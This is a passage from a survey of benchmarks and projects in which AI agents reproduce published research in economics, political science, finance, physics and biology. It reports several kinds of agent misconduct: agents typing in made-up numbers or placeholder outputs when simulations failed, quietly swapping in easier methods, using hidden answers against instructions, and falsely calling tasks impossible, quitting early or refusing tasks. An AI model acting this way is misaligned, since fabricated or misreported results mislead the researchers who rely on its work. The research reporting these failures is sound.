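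The stage scores are less reliable than the verdicts, because they depend on which model is the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, o3's score for design fell from 84 to 54, and GPT-5 overtook o3 on interpretation. They treat these scores as approximate.

The human verdicts can be wrong too, since a replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. The grading is still fair because the agent analyses the same new data and should get the same result.

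ReplicatorBench also took a lot of work to build, because a team of people had to carry out a full replication of each study first. Nguyen and colleagues say their sample is small because there are few well-documented replications. Almost half of their studies are experiments, for which a human replicator has to recruit new participants, while the agents only analyse the resulting data.

### How the choice of papers changes the score

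One way to compare these benchmarks is to imagine an agent that makes no technical mistakes with sound material but believes everything it reads, so it never reports a problem with a paper.

| Benchmark | Cases with nothing to report | The credulous agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | 211 of 221 questions | 95% |
| ReplicatorBench | 20 of 39 claims | 51% |
| REPRO-Bench | 48 of 112 papers | 43% |

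Kohler and colleagues use only papers that people have already reproduced. This sets *r* to 1 in the earlier formula, so the score equals the agent's skill. But the credulous agent could then score 100%.

Including bad papers fixes this but makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. REPRO-Bench gives the same penalty to an agent that misses a serious error and one that condemns a sound paper because it couldn't install a package. It is more useful to report two rates, the share of bad papers that the agent flags (*h*) and the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake (*f*). If a fraction *q* of all papers are bad, the share of its alarms that are correct is

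*qh* ÷ [*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

Zhang and colleagues' system had an *h* of 85% and an *f* of 35%. In journals like those in the mass reproduction, where about 15% of papers do not reproduce, only 30% of its alarms would be correct. If *h* and *f* stayed the same but 58% of papers did not fully reproduce, as in the undergraduates' study, 77% would be correct. An editor at a journal with strict data rules would therefore need a tool with far fewer false alarms, and anyone who wants to check thousands of articles by machine would need one even more.

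Estimating *h* requires many papers that are known to be bad, and REPRO-Bench has only 20 with a score of 1. Hu and colleagues suggest making more by preparing several versions of one paper's package, some with deliberate errors and some with the errors corrected. The designer would then know what was wrong and could test whether the agent found the errors. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because the authors and the journal's referees missed the real ones.

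## Checking whole journals by machine

People had already checked the papers in REPRO-Bench and given verdicts on them. An agent that works through a journal's whole archive has no such verdicts to check its results against. When its number differs from the printed one, either could be wrong, and someone has to work out which. Despite this difficulty, several teams ran agents over hundreds or thousands of papers in 2026. The share of papers that fell short ranged from 6% in one project to 78% in another, and much of that range arose because the teams compared different things.

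### Rerunning political science

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, checked only whether a paper's original code still produces the coefficients in its regression tables. They drew eight papers a year from each of three leading political science journals for 2010 to 2025, for a total of 384 papers containing 3,382 statistical models.

In their workflow, the language model Claude decides which step comes next, reads error messages and picks from a set of known repairs, but ordinary programs do all the arithmetic. The same version of the workflow therefore gives the same numbers every time it runs on the same files. The workflow handles a paper in five steps.

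1. It finds the link to the replication package in the paper's PDF and downloads the files.
2. It fixes file paths and software problems, runs all of the authors' code, and logs every regression that the code estimates.
3. It extracts the coefficients from the paper's regression tables, rounds the code's coefficients to the same number of decimal places, and looks for exact matches.
4. If no more than 80% of the coefficients match, it tries up to three rounds of repairs before settling on a verdict.
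5. For studies with certain designs, it runs a standard set of statistical checks on the reproduced results.

A paper counts as fully reproducible only if the workflow reproduces every coefficient in the main text's regression tables. Xu and Yang give the example of a 2017 paper on polling stations and vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran the paper's 25 scripts and matched 31 of 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four depended on survey data that the public package could not include. The paper therefore counts as only "largely reproducible", although the workflow found nothing wrong with its code.

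Of the 384 papers, 109 had no package and 24 relied on restricted data. The workflow could test the other 251, and 237 of them (94.4%) were fully reproducible. The rate for all papers was much lower before the journals adopted their transparency rules. In the table, Xu and Yang count missing packages as failures and weight the sample by how many papers each journal published.

| Journal | Rules date from | Fully reproducible before | Fully reproducible after |
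|---|---|---|---|
| *American Political Science Review* | 2016 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| *Journal of Politics* | 2015 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| All three | | 29.6% | 79.8% |

Xu and Yang credit the rules, especially verification, in which someone runs the code before the journal publishes the paper. The timing is consistent with that, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that political scientists were becoming more careful anyway. The evidence for verification in particular is weaker. The *American Journal of Political Science* hired outside verifiers in 2015, while the *Journal of Politics* began its own checks only around 2021. Yet the two journals' rates since 2015 differ by just three points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from requiring authors to deposit files.

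Fourteen papers had usable materials but fell short. In their notes on each case, Xu and Yang attribute eight of these failures to the authors' files, usually because a data file was missing or unreadable. In four, the workflow could not match the code's output to the printed tables, for instance because a table showed transformed coefficients. One case was ambiguous, and in the last, fragile code kept crashing after it had produced valid estimates. The notes for only one of the 14 describe code that ran but produced results different from the paper's.

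The workflow also repaired coding or packaging errors in ten papers, for example by installing missing Stata add-ons or correcting a column name. Without these repairs, the 94.4% figure would have been about four points lower.

Some of the matches may be coincidences, because the workflow compares every printed coefficient with every coefficient the code produces. A printed 0.02 matches anything between 0.015 and 0.025, and a large package that estimates hundreds of regressions could easily produce a number in that range for a different coefficient.

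Xu and Yang could also check the workflow against a separate set of 67 papers, whose main estimates an earlier project had verified by hand. The workflow could find the packages for only 55, but it reproduced all 67 when the researchers supplied archived copies. This is good evidence that it can run other people's code, but it doesn't show whether the workflow would notice a result that failed to reproduce, because all 67 were already known to reproduce.

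### Flags on 3,460 economics articles

Schwartz and colleagues downloaded all 4,452 available replication packages for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals. A language model tried to reproduce the original calculations from each package and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

A discrepancy here is a disagreement between a recomputed result and the published one. The total counts articles, so a wrong digit in an appendix table adds as much to it as a headline result that falls apart. Long papers also have many chances to contain a small slip. If a paper reports *m* numbers and each has an independent chance *e* of disagreeing with the code, the chance of at least one disagreement is

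1 − (1 − *e*)ᵐ

For a hypothetical paper with 500 numbers and an *e* of 0.3%, this comes to 78%. Real discrepancies tend to cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a literature in which 99.7% of the numbers are right could still produce a figure like this one. Xu and Yang's much lower failure rate covers only the coefficients in main-text regression tables and leaves out appendices, figures, descriptive statistics and standard errors.

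A smaller exercise suggests how many flags are serious. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist*, which worked with Refine, a company that checks research with AI. Refine took 100 random papers that the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person looked over the serious errors. The review produced 4,158 flags, about 42 per paper. Many were questions of interpretation or mismatches between tables and text. Only one paper in ten had a grave error, though that is still a lot for the most selective journals in economics.

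Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check their own workflow, since a model that regenerates the published numbers has probably understood the code. When they learn something from one case, they change the workflow and apply the change to the whole collection. This should remove recurring mistakes, but it can't show what share of the flags are correct. They say the work is ongoing and the computing is less complete for appendices than for articles, so the total may still change.

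They also disclose that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and that Anthropic does not endorse the results. Anthropic sells language models, so it has an interest in evidence that they are useful to researchers. That interest bears most directly on the paper's other findings, including that the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles and suggested a worthwhile extension in 923. The team plans to release the workflow publicly, which would let others test these claims.

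The workflow can also test whether a result depends on very little data. Schwartz and colleagues removed single units from the data of 1,908 articles and looked for estimates that changed by more than 100%, or

|*b*(without the unit) − *b*| ÷ |*b*| > 1

where *b* is the published estimate. They found at least one in 963 articles, about half. In LaLonde's experiment, a single trainee would have needed 1978 earnings about $262,000 above the average trainee's for his removal to wipe out the $886 effect. An estimate that one unit can wipe out therefore usually rests on a tiny group or an extreme value.

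The figure of 963 needs the same caution as the 3,460. An article counts if any of its estimates is fragile, even if it isn't the main one. Measuring changes in percentages also exaggerates the fragility of estimates near zero. If an author reports an effect of 0.001 as evidence of no effect, a change to 0.003 is a 200% increase but doesn't change the conclusion.

### Rebuilding finance results without the authors' files

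Xu and Yang, like Schwartz and colleagues, could test only papers whose authors had shared their files. Finance researchers often use the same commercial databases, so an agent with access to them can try to rebuild a paper's result without the authors' files. Schwartz and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Muravyev used a language-model pipeline to do this for the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals. The pipeline then re-estimated 1,005 of those results on data from later years, so the study was a re-implementation followed by a new-data replication.

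An agent that starts from the databases won't repeat a bug in the original code, but a mismatch is much harder to interpret, as a second finance project shows. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, studied 324 papers that draw on 13 natural experiments, such as a trial that changed short-selling rules for some stocks. Their agents ran on two recent Claude models. They found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for nearly all the others.

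Gao and Xiao counted an estimate as reproduced if it had the published sign, a *p*-value of 0.10 or less, and a size close to the original. Their agents reproduced 128 of 305 claims, or 42%. The rate for human teams with the authors' files was over 85%, but their task was far easier.

Gao and Xiao give several reasons why a correct paper might fail. The agents used 2026 versions of databases that the authors had downloaded years earlier, and for 77 papers they had to substitute other data for at least one source. The agents could also make mistakes. Gao and Xiao tried to limit these by having scripts check the files from each step and never letting an agent check its own work, but they acknowledge some errors will have got through.

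They argue that their measures are more than noise because the results vary with the characteristics of the papers. For example, the agents' success rate in reproducing estimates was 46 percentage points higher when they had found the authors' data or code. This doesn't show whether the authors or the agents were at fault in the failures. Authors who share their files may be more careful, but an agent with those files also has less to guess.

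The same difficulty affects their robustness checks. The agents re-estimated each claim under combinations of defensible choices, with a median of 192 versions per paper. On average, 68% of the versions kept the published sign, but only 25% kept the sign and had a *p*-value below 0.10. That 25% average breaks down into 41% for claims the agents had reproduced and 14% for the others. Some of the claims they had not reproduced may be fragile, but if an agent built the wrong dataset, every version estimated from it would also be wrong.

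Gao and Xiao applied the same statistical tests to every version of the analysis behind each reproduced claim. The published version held up in 81% of cases. Support fell to 64% when an agent changed one choice in the analysis and to 47% when it changed three or more. An agent that guesses wrong about a few details the paper left out can therefore fail to support a published result, even though none of its choices looks like a mistake.

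### Whose error is it?

Each kind of outcome has an innocent explanation and a damaging one.

| What happens | How the paper could be at fault | How the agent could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' code stops | A file is missing from the package | It set up the software wrongly or ran the scripts in the wrong order |
| The code runs but gives a different number | The authors changed the code after writing the table | It compared the number with the wrong cell |
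| The authors' code matches, but newly written code does not | The text leaves out or misdescribes a step | It misread the text or made a coding mistake |
| Everything matches | The code contains an error that the published number shares | It found the right number by luck |

The most useful precaution is to run a paper's original code unchanged before doing anything else. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) does this for papers whose results a newer statistical method might overturn. The original code exactly reproduced 279 of 301 printed estimates. If the newer method gives a different answer for one of those 279, a broken setup or a misread table is unlikely to be the cause. Gao and Xiao had no such baseline for most of the papers in their study.

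When the original code and the agent's code give different results, someone can compare them line by line to find where the numbers diverge. A language model can make the first comparison, as in the system Kohler and colleagues built to trace each mismatch to its cause, but its diagnosis also needs checking.

Nobody has to check thousands of flags by hand to learn how reliable they are. A random sample is enough. If a proportion *p* of the flags in a sample of *n* are correct, the standard error is

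√[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ]

If experts check a random sample of 100 flags, the standard error of the share that are real is at most 5 percentage points, so a few weeks of expert work could show whether most of a project's flags are real. But sampling flags can't reveal the errors the agent missed. To measure those, researchers need papers with known errors.

### Testing the checkers on known errors

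Between January and April 2026, Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies. They could not afford to have people review the papers, so they needed a checker they could trust. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a classification of errors in such papers, and a benchmark that tests whether automated checkers find them. Each paper in the main set has one known error. Each paper in a smaller set has two, to test whether one error makes the checker miss the other.

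Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measure recall, the share of the known errors that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The first reasoning models, about 18 months before the September 2026 version of the paper, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about 90 times less than a year earlier, and combinations made mostly of models with downloadable weights were especially good value.

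The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. It also covers only the kinds of error in the classification, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise and don't claim is complete. To measure precision, they had an expert judge the flags from an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The 99% recall and the precision result are therefore for different checkers. An editor needs both measures for the same checker, because a checker can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. The editor also can't use a checker's stated confidence to decide which papers a person may skip, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found it too unreliable.

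The two researchers have since run an AI checker over their 1,000 generated papers. According to the article that Cowen quotes, the checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. *The Economist* warns against comparing this result directly with Refine's figure of one in ten for published papers, because the two used different methods.

Michael Wiebe's *Can AI do replications?* is a much smaller test, but its errors come from a real published paper. Wiebe had already found ten problems in a 2021 article by the economist Enrico Moretti on whether inventors produce more patents when they work in larger clusters. He gave the article's text and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and graded them out of ten on each problem. He also tried Refine's tool, which is not designed for evaluating code.

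GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.9 and Refine averaged 2.3. All three found the most clear-cut bug, which was that Moretti's code calculated changes over time without first sorting the data by city, so some of the "changes" were differences between cities. Both GPT models missed an error in how the code counted citations per patent, because noticing it meant checking another file to see how the code had defined each variable. They also had trouble with conceptual mistakes, and neither noticed that one analysis adjusted twice for the size of an inventor's team.

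The averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual problems differ widely. GPT-5.4 got full marks for finding variables missing from one regression, while GPT-5.2 got 1 out of 10. Wiebe had seen GPT-5.2 catch the same error before. Taking the better of the two scores on each problem gives an average of 7.2, which supports running more than one model, or the same model more than once.

These scores are well below the five in six errors that the best models found on CRED at around the same time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since Wiebe gave partial credit and used a single paper that he graded himself. The problems in his test were also harder in ways that matter for checking journals. There were ten in one paper, several spanned more than one file, and the journal's referees had presumably missed them. Stronger models have appeared since, and a coding agent that could run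 the programs might do better than a chatbot that only read them. Wiebe notes that he tested only for missed errors, and he suggests also giving the models results he believes are correct, to see whether they report problems that aren't there.

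## Replicating natural science papers

LaLonde's $886 is the difference between two averages, which a spreadsheet can compute in a second. In physics, chemistry and biology, a published number often comes from a computation that takes hours, such as simulating an antenna or analyzing raw DNA sequences. If an agent describes the antenna incorrectly, the simulation will usually still run and produce a plausible number.

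### What makes these papers harder

Natural scientists rely heavily on solvers, programs that work out how a physical system behaves by solving its equations approximately. For example, engineers simulate antennas in Ansys HFSS, and materials scientists calculate the properties of crystals in Quantum ESPRESSO. Each solver has its own conventions and settings, and an agent that writes good Python may not know them. Deng, Wang and colleagues built the 100 simulation tasks in *QMP-Bench* from 21 papers on systems of many interacting quantum particles. Agents have to use that field's numerical libraries.

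The solver may be faulty. Huang (2026), in *Towards grounded autonomous research*, wanted an agent to replicate a 2016 paper on very small transistors. The paper relied on a solver that nobody had updated since. The solver leaked memory, which made its numbers drift without any error message. Huang's work was mainly to repair the solver, and the agent did the rest of the reproduction.

Some datasets are also very large. The largest in BixBench3, a biology benchmark, is 241 gigabytes, far more than an agent can read or an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The agent has to process it in stages and may not find out for hours that an early stage went wrong.

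To replicate a theoretical paper, an agent may have to derive an equation before it can write any code. *PhysMaster* (2025) introduces PRL-Bench, a set of 100 physics tasks that includes derivations. Its designers changed the targets to differ from the published results, which makes a remembered answer less useful.

Notation also causes trouble, because physicists use the same letter for different things. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lattice QCD, the simulation of quarks on a grid. The paper being replicated specified the quarks by their mass, but the agent switched to a newer convention based on a quantity written κ. It then took the paper's *k* to be κ, when *k* was actually the string tension, which describes the force between quarks.

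### A plausible number from an unconverged simulation

Many solvers divide space into a grid and calculate values only at the grid points. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A simulation has converged when a finer grid no longer changes the result noticeably. Before that point, the output can look normal even though it is still inaccurate.

Take an invented example. A paper describes two mirrors 775 nanometres apart and reports that light resonates between them at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, twice the gap. An agent misreads a diagram and enters a gap of 762.5 nanometres, for which the correct answer is 1,525. It then runs the simulation on a coarse grid. With a gap *d*, *N* grid cells between the mirrors and very short time steps, a standard method gives a wavelength of

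λ = 2*d* × *x* ÷ sin(*x*), where *x* = π ÷ (2*N*)

This is always slightly too long, and the error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

| Grid cells between the mirrors | Wavelength with the wrong gap (nm) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,550.4 |
| 10 | 1,531.3 |
| 20 | 1,526.6 |
| 40 | 1,525.4 |

On the coarsest grid, the two mistakes almost cancel, and the agent's result is within 0.03% of the paper's. An agent that entered the correct gap but used the same coarse grid would get 1,575.8. A grader who looked only at the final number would pass the first agent and might fail the second.

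The usual precaution is to repeat the simulation on finer grids and record how the answer changes. Wu and colleagues require such records in PaperBenchX. In one of its public tasks, an agent uses Meep, a free solver, to simulate how light resonates in a layered grating. The agent must submit the raw spectra, logs and evidence of convergence. If it can't find a resonance, it must report that instead of filling in the paper's value.

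Convergence alone doesn't show that the model is right. The finest grid in the example has converged on the answer for the wrong gap. Qiu and colleagues also saw that when equations had more than one solution, agents' programs sometimes settled on a wrong one because the agent had chosen a poor starting point or lost track of the right branch.

### Astrophysics with the authors' help

In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) chose astrophysics because most of its daily work is computational and its data are often public. They divided 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the source paper's own authors. These authors also supplied code, data and the correct answers. The main results of each paper had to be computable in under six hours on a workstation with one GPU, though authors could supply intermediate data in place of a few computationally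 demanding steps.

The tasks would take an expert between a few minutes and several weeks. In one of the easiest, the agent counts how many stars in a catalogue meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). In one of the hardest, it must write the core of a program that simulates gravity between large numbers of particles, then show that the typical error in the forces is about 0.001%.

Ye and colleagues wanted to measure both correctness and faithfulness, meaning whether the agent followed the paper's method. The automatic grader checks only numbers, and a task earns credit only if every number falls within a tolerance set by the authors. To judge faithfulness more directly, ten of the papers' authors read the logs of three models working on their papers. Their average marks ranged from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for understanding the task and from 2.8 to 3.4 for carrying it out.

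Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the seven models, at 22%, and the other six scored between 14% and 19%. The paper's abstract still says that the best models scored under 20%. When only the best of several attempts was counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39%. It could do many of the tasks some of the time, but that is of limited use to a scientist who doesn't know the answer and can't tell which attempt to trust.

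Ye and colleagues hid each paper's relevant results from the models. When they left the results visible in a single test run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, even though its instructions prohibited using them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did not improve.

Ye and colleagues also tested how many answers the agents remembered by making them guess without running code. No model got more than 9% right. They conclude that memory is not a concern, but this depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 guessed about 8% correctly and normally scored only 16%, so memory could explain up to half of its normal score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed only 5% correctly.

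Many runs failed because the agent gave up. Agents had six hours, but the median run lasted five minutes for o3 and two minutes for o4-mini. They often said that a task was impossible or needed more computing power when neither was true. Other agents ran out of time or memory because they wrote inefficient programs for large datasets.

The conceptual mistakes were harder to spot. One paper studies gas in galaxies by splitting the light it emits at certain wavelengths into a narrow and a broad component, and focuses mainly on the gas that produces the broad component. Claude 3.7 Sonnet split the light fairly well in the first task. In a later task, it wrote new code that fitted only one component, and recorded that there was no broad component, as if it had looked for one and found nothing. It then mixed measurements from the two kinds of gas to estimate how much gas was flowing out of the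 galaxies. An expert on the paper caught this by reading the code, but Ye and colleagues warn that someone outside the field might miss it.

### Writing the physics from scratch

The PRBench tasks come from more than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics. Qiu and colleagues describe the 30 tasks as covering 11 subfields, though their list has 13. For each paper, experts wrote their own program and reproduced the main figures and tables, and a different expert checked the results. The grader compares the agent's numbers with the experts' results, so nobody has to read values off a published graph.

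The agent gets the paper and instructions, and has to write the algorithms itself. A grading agent scores the attempt on four parts:

score = 0.05 × understanding + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in the company's own scaffold, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the paper, 43% for code, 21% for data (how closely its numbers matched the experts') and 92% for completeness (handing in all the files). Understanding and completeness are together worth only a tenth of the marks but made up a quarter of its total. The same model scored 28.5% in a different scaffold, and four other models scored between 18% and 21%. No agent scored above 90% on all four parts of any task.

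Small errors that produced no error message caused much of the failure. In a task about shaping very short laser pulses, an agent left out a routine step that puts the data in the right order for a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the program measured almost nothing in the time window where the pulse should have been. In another task, a missing factor of *i*, the square root of −1, turned a whole set of results into "not a number". Agents almost never worked backwards from an odd result to find its cause, or tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

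Some agents replaced the paper's method with an easier one. One task required a model of the atomic nucleus in which the particles' motion shapes the forces on them, but the agent used fixed forces. Its results for the nucleus's size and total binding energy were still reasonably good, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. Checking only the size and total binding energy would not have revealed the substitution.

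Several agents made up results when their simulations failed. One was supposed to simulate a chain of quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along it, improving the solution each time, but its code only repeated the preparatory stage. The program that produced the figures then plotted numbers the agent had typed in instead of the simulation's output. The instructions had forbidden this, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents gradually lose track of their instructions during long runs.

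Huang got much better results at about the same time. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, and came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims. Its task was easier in at least two ways. Quantum ESPRESSO already contained the physics, so the agent mostly had to choose the right inputs and run the steps in order. The agent also chose which claims it could attempt in the two to four hours it had per paper, so the 571 exclude those it judged out of reach.

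In early runs, Claude often wrongly reported that the solver Quantum ESPRESSO couldn't do a calculation. Huang gave Claude two short text files about the solver and a rule to consult them before reporting that something was impossible. In a test on 15 papers, these false reports disappeared.

Huang's agent also found possible errors in the papers themselves. One paper reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts between two energy levels in tungsten disulfide. The agent calculated 429, and experiments give 400 to 410. For a similar material, the agent's result was within 2% of the paper's. A grader with a 5% tolerance would have marked the agent wrong on tungsten disulfide, although its answer is closer to the experiments. The agent raised concerns like this for 42% of the papers without being asked, and 86 of its 88 concerns arose only after it had run a calculation.

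### Biology from raw data

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out all the analysis in a biology study. Koch works at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI agents for scientists. Each of the 20 tasks gives the agent a research objective, a general plan, and the raw data from a published paper. The datasets range from 7 to 241 gigabytes and average 67.

In a typical study of gene activity, the agent starts with millions of short genetic sequences from a laboratory machine. It works out which gene each sequence came from and counts the sequences for each gene. It then tests which genes are more active in one group of samples than another, and looks for biological processes that those genes share. The agent saves the output of each stage, and a program compares each output with the version from the published study.

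The 20 tasks have 138 of these outputs in total. Of these, 56 come directly from the raw data, 44 need a second stage of analysis, and 38 need three or more stages. An agent's score on a task is the share of outputs that match the published files. Koch therefore has to tell agents which methods to use, because an equally valid method could give a different table and lose marks.

Koch tested 13 models in August 2026. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%, and the worst scored zero. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525.

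Across all models, 30% of the outputs that came directly from the raw data matched, compared with 24% of those that needed three or more stages. This drop is small for outputs that depend on several earlier steps, which suggests that most failed attempts failed at the first stage and that agents that got past it could often do the rest. Later outputs may also tolerate small errors in earlier ones. Scores were lower on larger datasets, which fits with raw data processing being a large part of the difficulty.

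Koch had a language model read the logs and outputs of every run and label the failures. Stopping too early and repeating the same failed step were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. Low-scoring runs were also more likely to contain synthetic or placeholder outputs, meaning files in the right format with no real analysis behind them. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, only one stopped too early and none repeatedly retried a failed step.

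An agent may quit or repeat itself because it has already made a mistake it can't find, so these labels don't prove that persistence would have improved the weaker runs. Models with similar averages also did well on different tasks. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 were about three points apart overall, but on a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, one scored 50% and the other 25%.

### Simulations in specialist software

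PaperBenchX covers the widest range of scientific tools. Its 93 tasks run in ten software environments, including HFSS for antennas, Quantum ESPRESSO for materials and several simulators for robots. An expert solved each task, and the logs and raw output from that solution are the reference for grading. The 93 rubrics contain 3,168 items in total. Agents can see the published numbers but not the rubric, the tolerances or the expert's files. They have 4 to 72 hours, depending on the task.

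As in PaperBench, results count only if a clean rerun regenerates them, and here the rerun is offline. Wu and colleagues divide the rubric items into three stages.

| Stage | What it covers | Average of ten agents | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The scientific model, its assumptions and its settings | 62.7% | 72.7% |
| Execution | Running the solver properly and keeping the evidence | 61.8% | 69.4% |
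| Validation | Processing the results and showing that they support the claim | 42.9% | 52.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and fully reproduced 13 tasks (13.98%), scoring above 90% on each. Agents scored at least 80% on both of the first two stages, modelling and execution, in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts were full reproductions.

In a real task similar to the mirror example, the agent had to simulate eight small antennas in a smartphone and show that they worked efficiently without interfering with one another. Claude Opus 5 ran simulations that converged well, on grids of more than half a million cells, and got several secondary results right. But its antennas reflected too much of the signal at the frequencies that mattered, so it missed the paper's main result. GPT-6 Astra failed in the same way. It had defined one critical length as a parameter but never used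 it in the model.

A task on a device that passes light onto an optical chip required 39 simulations. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the best modelling score on this task, but one of its solvers returned "not a number" instead of a result. Wu and colleagues suggest checking one case thoroughly before running the full set, and stopping as soon as an invalid value like this appears.

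Taking more turns did not reliably improve scores. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and scored 58%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 373 and scored 45%. An agent that builds the wrong model at the start can spend hours making its calculations more precise without fixing the model.

Average scores by field range from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so an overall score for "natural science" depends heavily on the mix of fields. In PaperBenchX, 70 of the 93 tasks are in electromagnetism and optics. The high materials score is consistent with Huang's results on Quantum ESPRESSO papers, but it comes from only four tasks.

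Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, and Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's attempts at those instead, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's work. The scores also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded the items requiring scientific judgement and was itself one of the ten models tested. Wu and colleagues have made 12 tasks public and keep the other 81 private to limit contamination. Three of the public tasks need commercial software that the researchers can't distribute.

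### Which scores are out of date

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), lists five newer models above the best score from August. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 score slightly lower.

The gain since August is about four percentage points, less than one task contributes to the score. Differences this small may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, for instance, scored 40.6%, below the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.0%. The fall in cost is clearer. GPT-6 Luna scored 36.9% at an average of $1.18 per task, while GPT-5.4 mini, which scored almost the same in August, cost $8.47.

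In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on ReplicationBench (22%) and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on PRBench (34%). Several generations of models have replaced these two since late 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Some failures have persisted in newer models. Agents still quit early and produced placeholder data in BixBench3 in August 2026, and still simulated the wrong antenna in PaperBenchX in October.

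PaperBenchX's figures date only from October 2026, but they may already be too low. Wu and colleagues did not test Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, and both rank above GPT-6 Astra on BixBench3.

### Experiments at the bench

None of these benchmarks requires an agent to run a physical experiment. In BixBench3, the agent starts work after the laboratory machines have produced their data. Ye and colleagues excluded papers whose main contribution included a new way of collecting data, and Qiu and colleagues chose only papers with computational results. The robots in PaperBenchX operate in simulators.

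The main reason is that laboratory experiments require so much expertise, time and equipment. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* describes these requirements as too great for tests of language models. It introduces SciGym, in which agents design experiments on simulated biological systems and analyse the results. SciGym tests how well agents choose experiments, a choice mostly settled by the paper being replicated in the four replication benchmarks. However, its simulator always carries out the agent's instructions correctly.

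In a lab, a large part of replicating a paper is getting the experiment to work. A researcher may need a particular batch of a chemical, or a technique that the paper describes in half a sentence. An agent that starts from the published data has to assume that the experiment was done properly. If the original researchers had contaminated their samples, the agent could repeat every step of their analysis correctly and report that the paper replicates.

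## Writing a task that can be graded

After choosing a paper and deciding what to give the agent, a benchmark's designers have to define success precisely enough for two graders to reach the same verdict. The paper's purpose is to explain a finding, so it doesn't include this definition. Designers have to list the paper's claims, choose which ones count, fill in missing details, decide how close a result must be, and try the task out.

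### From prose to requirements

LaLonde found that the programme raised the men's 1978 earnings by about $886. "The agent has replicated the earnings effect" would be a poor requirement, because graders could disagree about a result of $870 from 700 men. A designer could instead grade four requirements separately: the agent's code keeps 722 men, uses 1978 earnings as the outcome, runs the right regression, and gets a coefficient within an agreed distance of $886. An agent that picks the wrong sample can then earn credit for the right regression.

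*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,491 claims drawn from 30 machine-learning papers. Each claim has to come from an identifiable passage, describe a single decision, and be checkable by reading code. Language-model agents proposed the claims, and human reviewers rejected about 17% and revised many more. Some of the proposed claims described an earlier method that the paper only cited, and keeping them would have penalised the agents being tested for not building something the paper never used. Others treated reported results as instructions, were filed under the wrong type, or split up steps that make sense only together.

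Automatically generated lists of criteria also have gaps. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes a system whose extracted criteria covered 79% of the leaves in *PaperBench*'s human-written rubrics. Most of the missing leaves depended on figures or on information outside the main text. The system's precision was only 60%, largely because it also listed basic definitions and formulas that the human writers had left out.

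The size of each requirement also affects the score. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold. All 12 did best on claims about single values, such as a setting, and worst on claims about datasets, comparison methods and evaluation procedures. The researchers say this is because each of the harder claims combines several decisions, and the agent must get all of them right. Splitting those claims might therefore raise an agent's score even if its work stayed the same.

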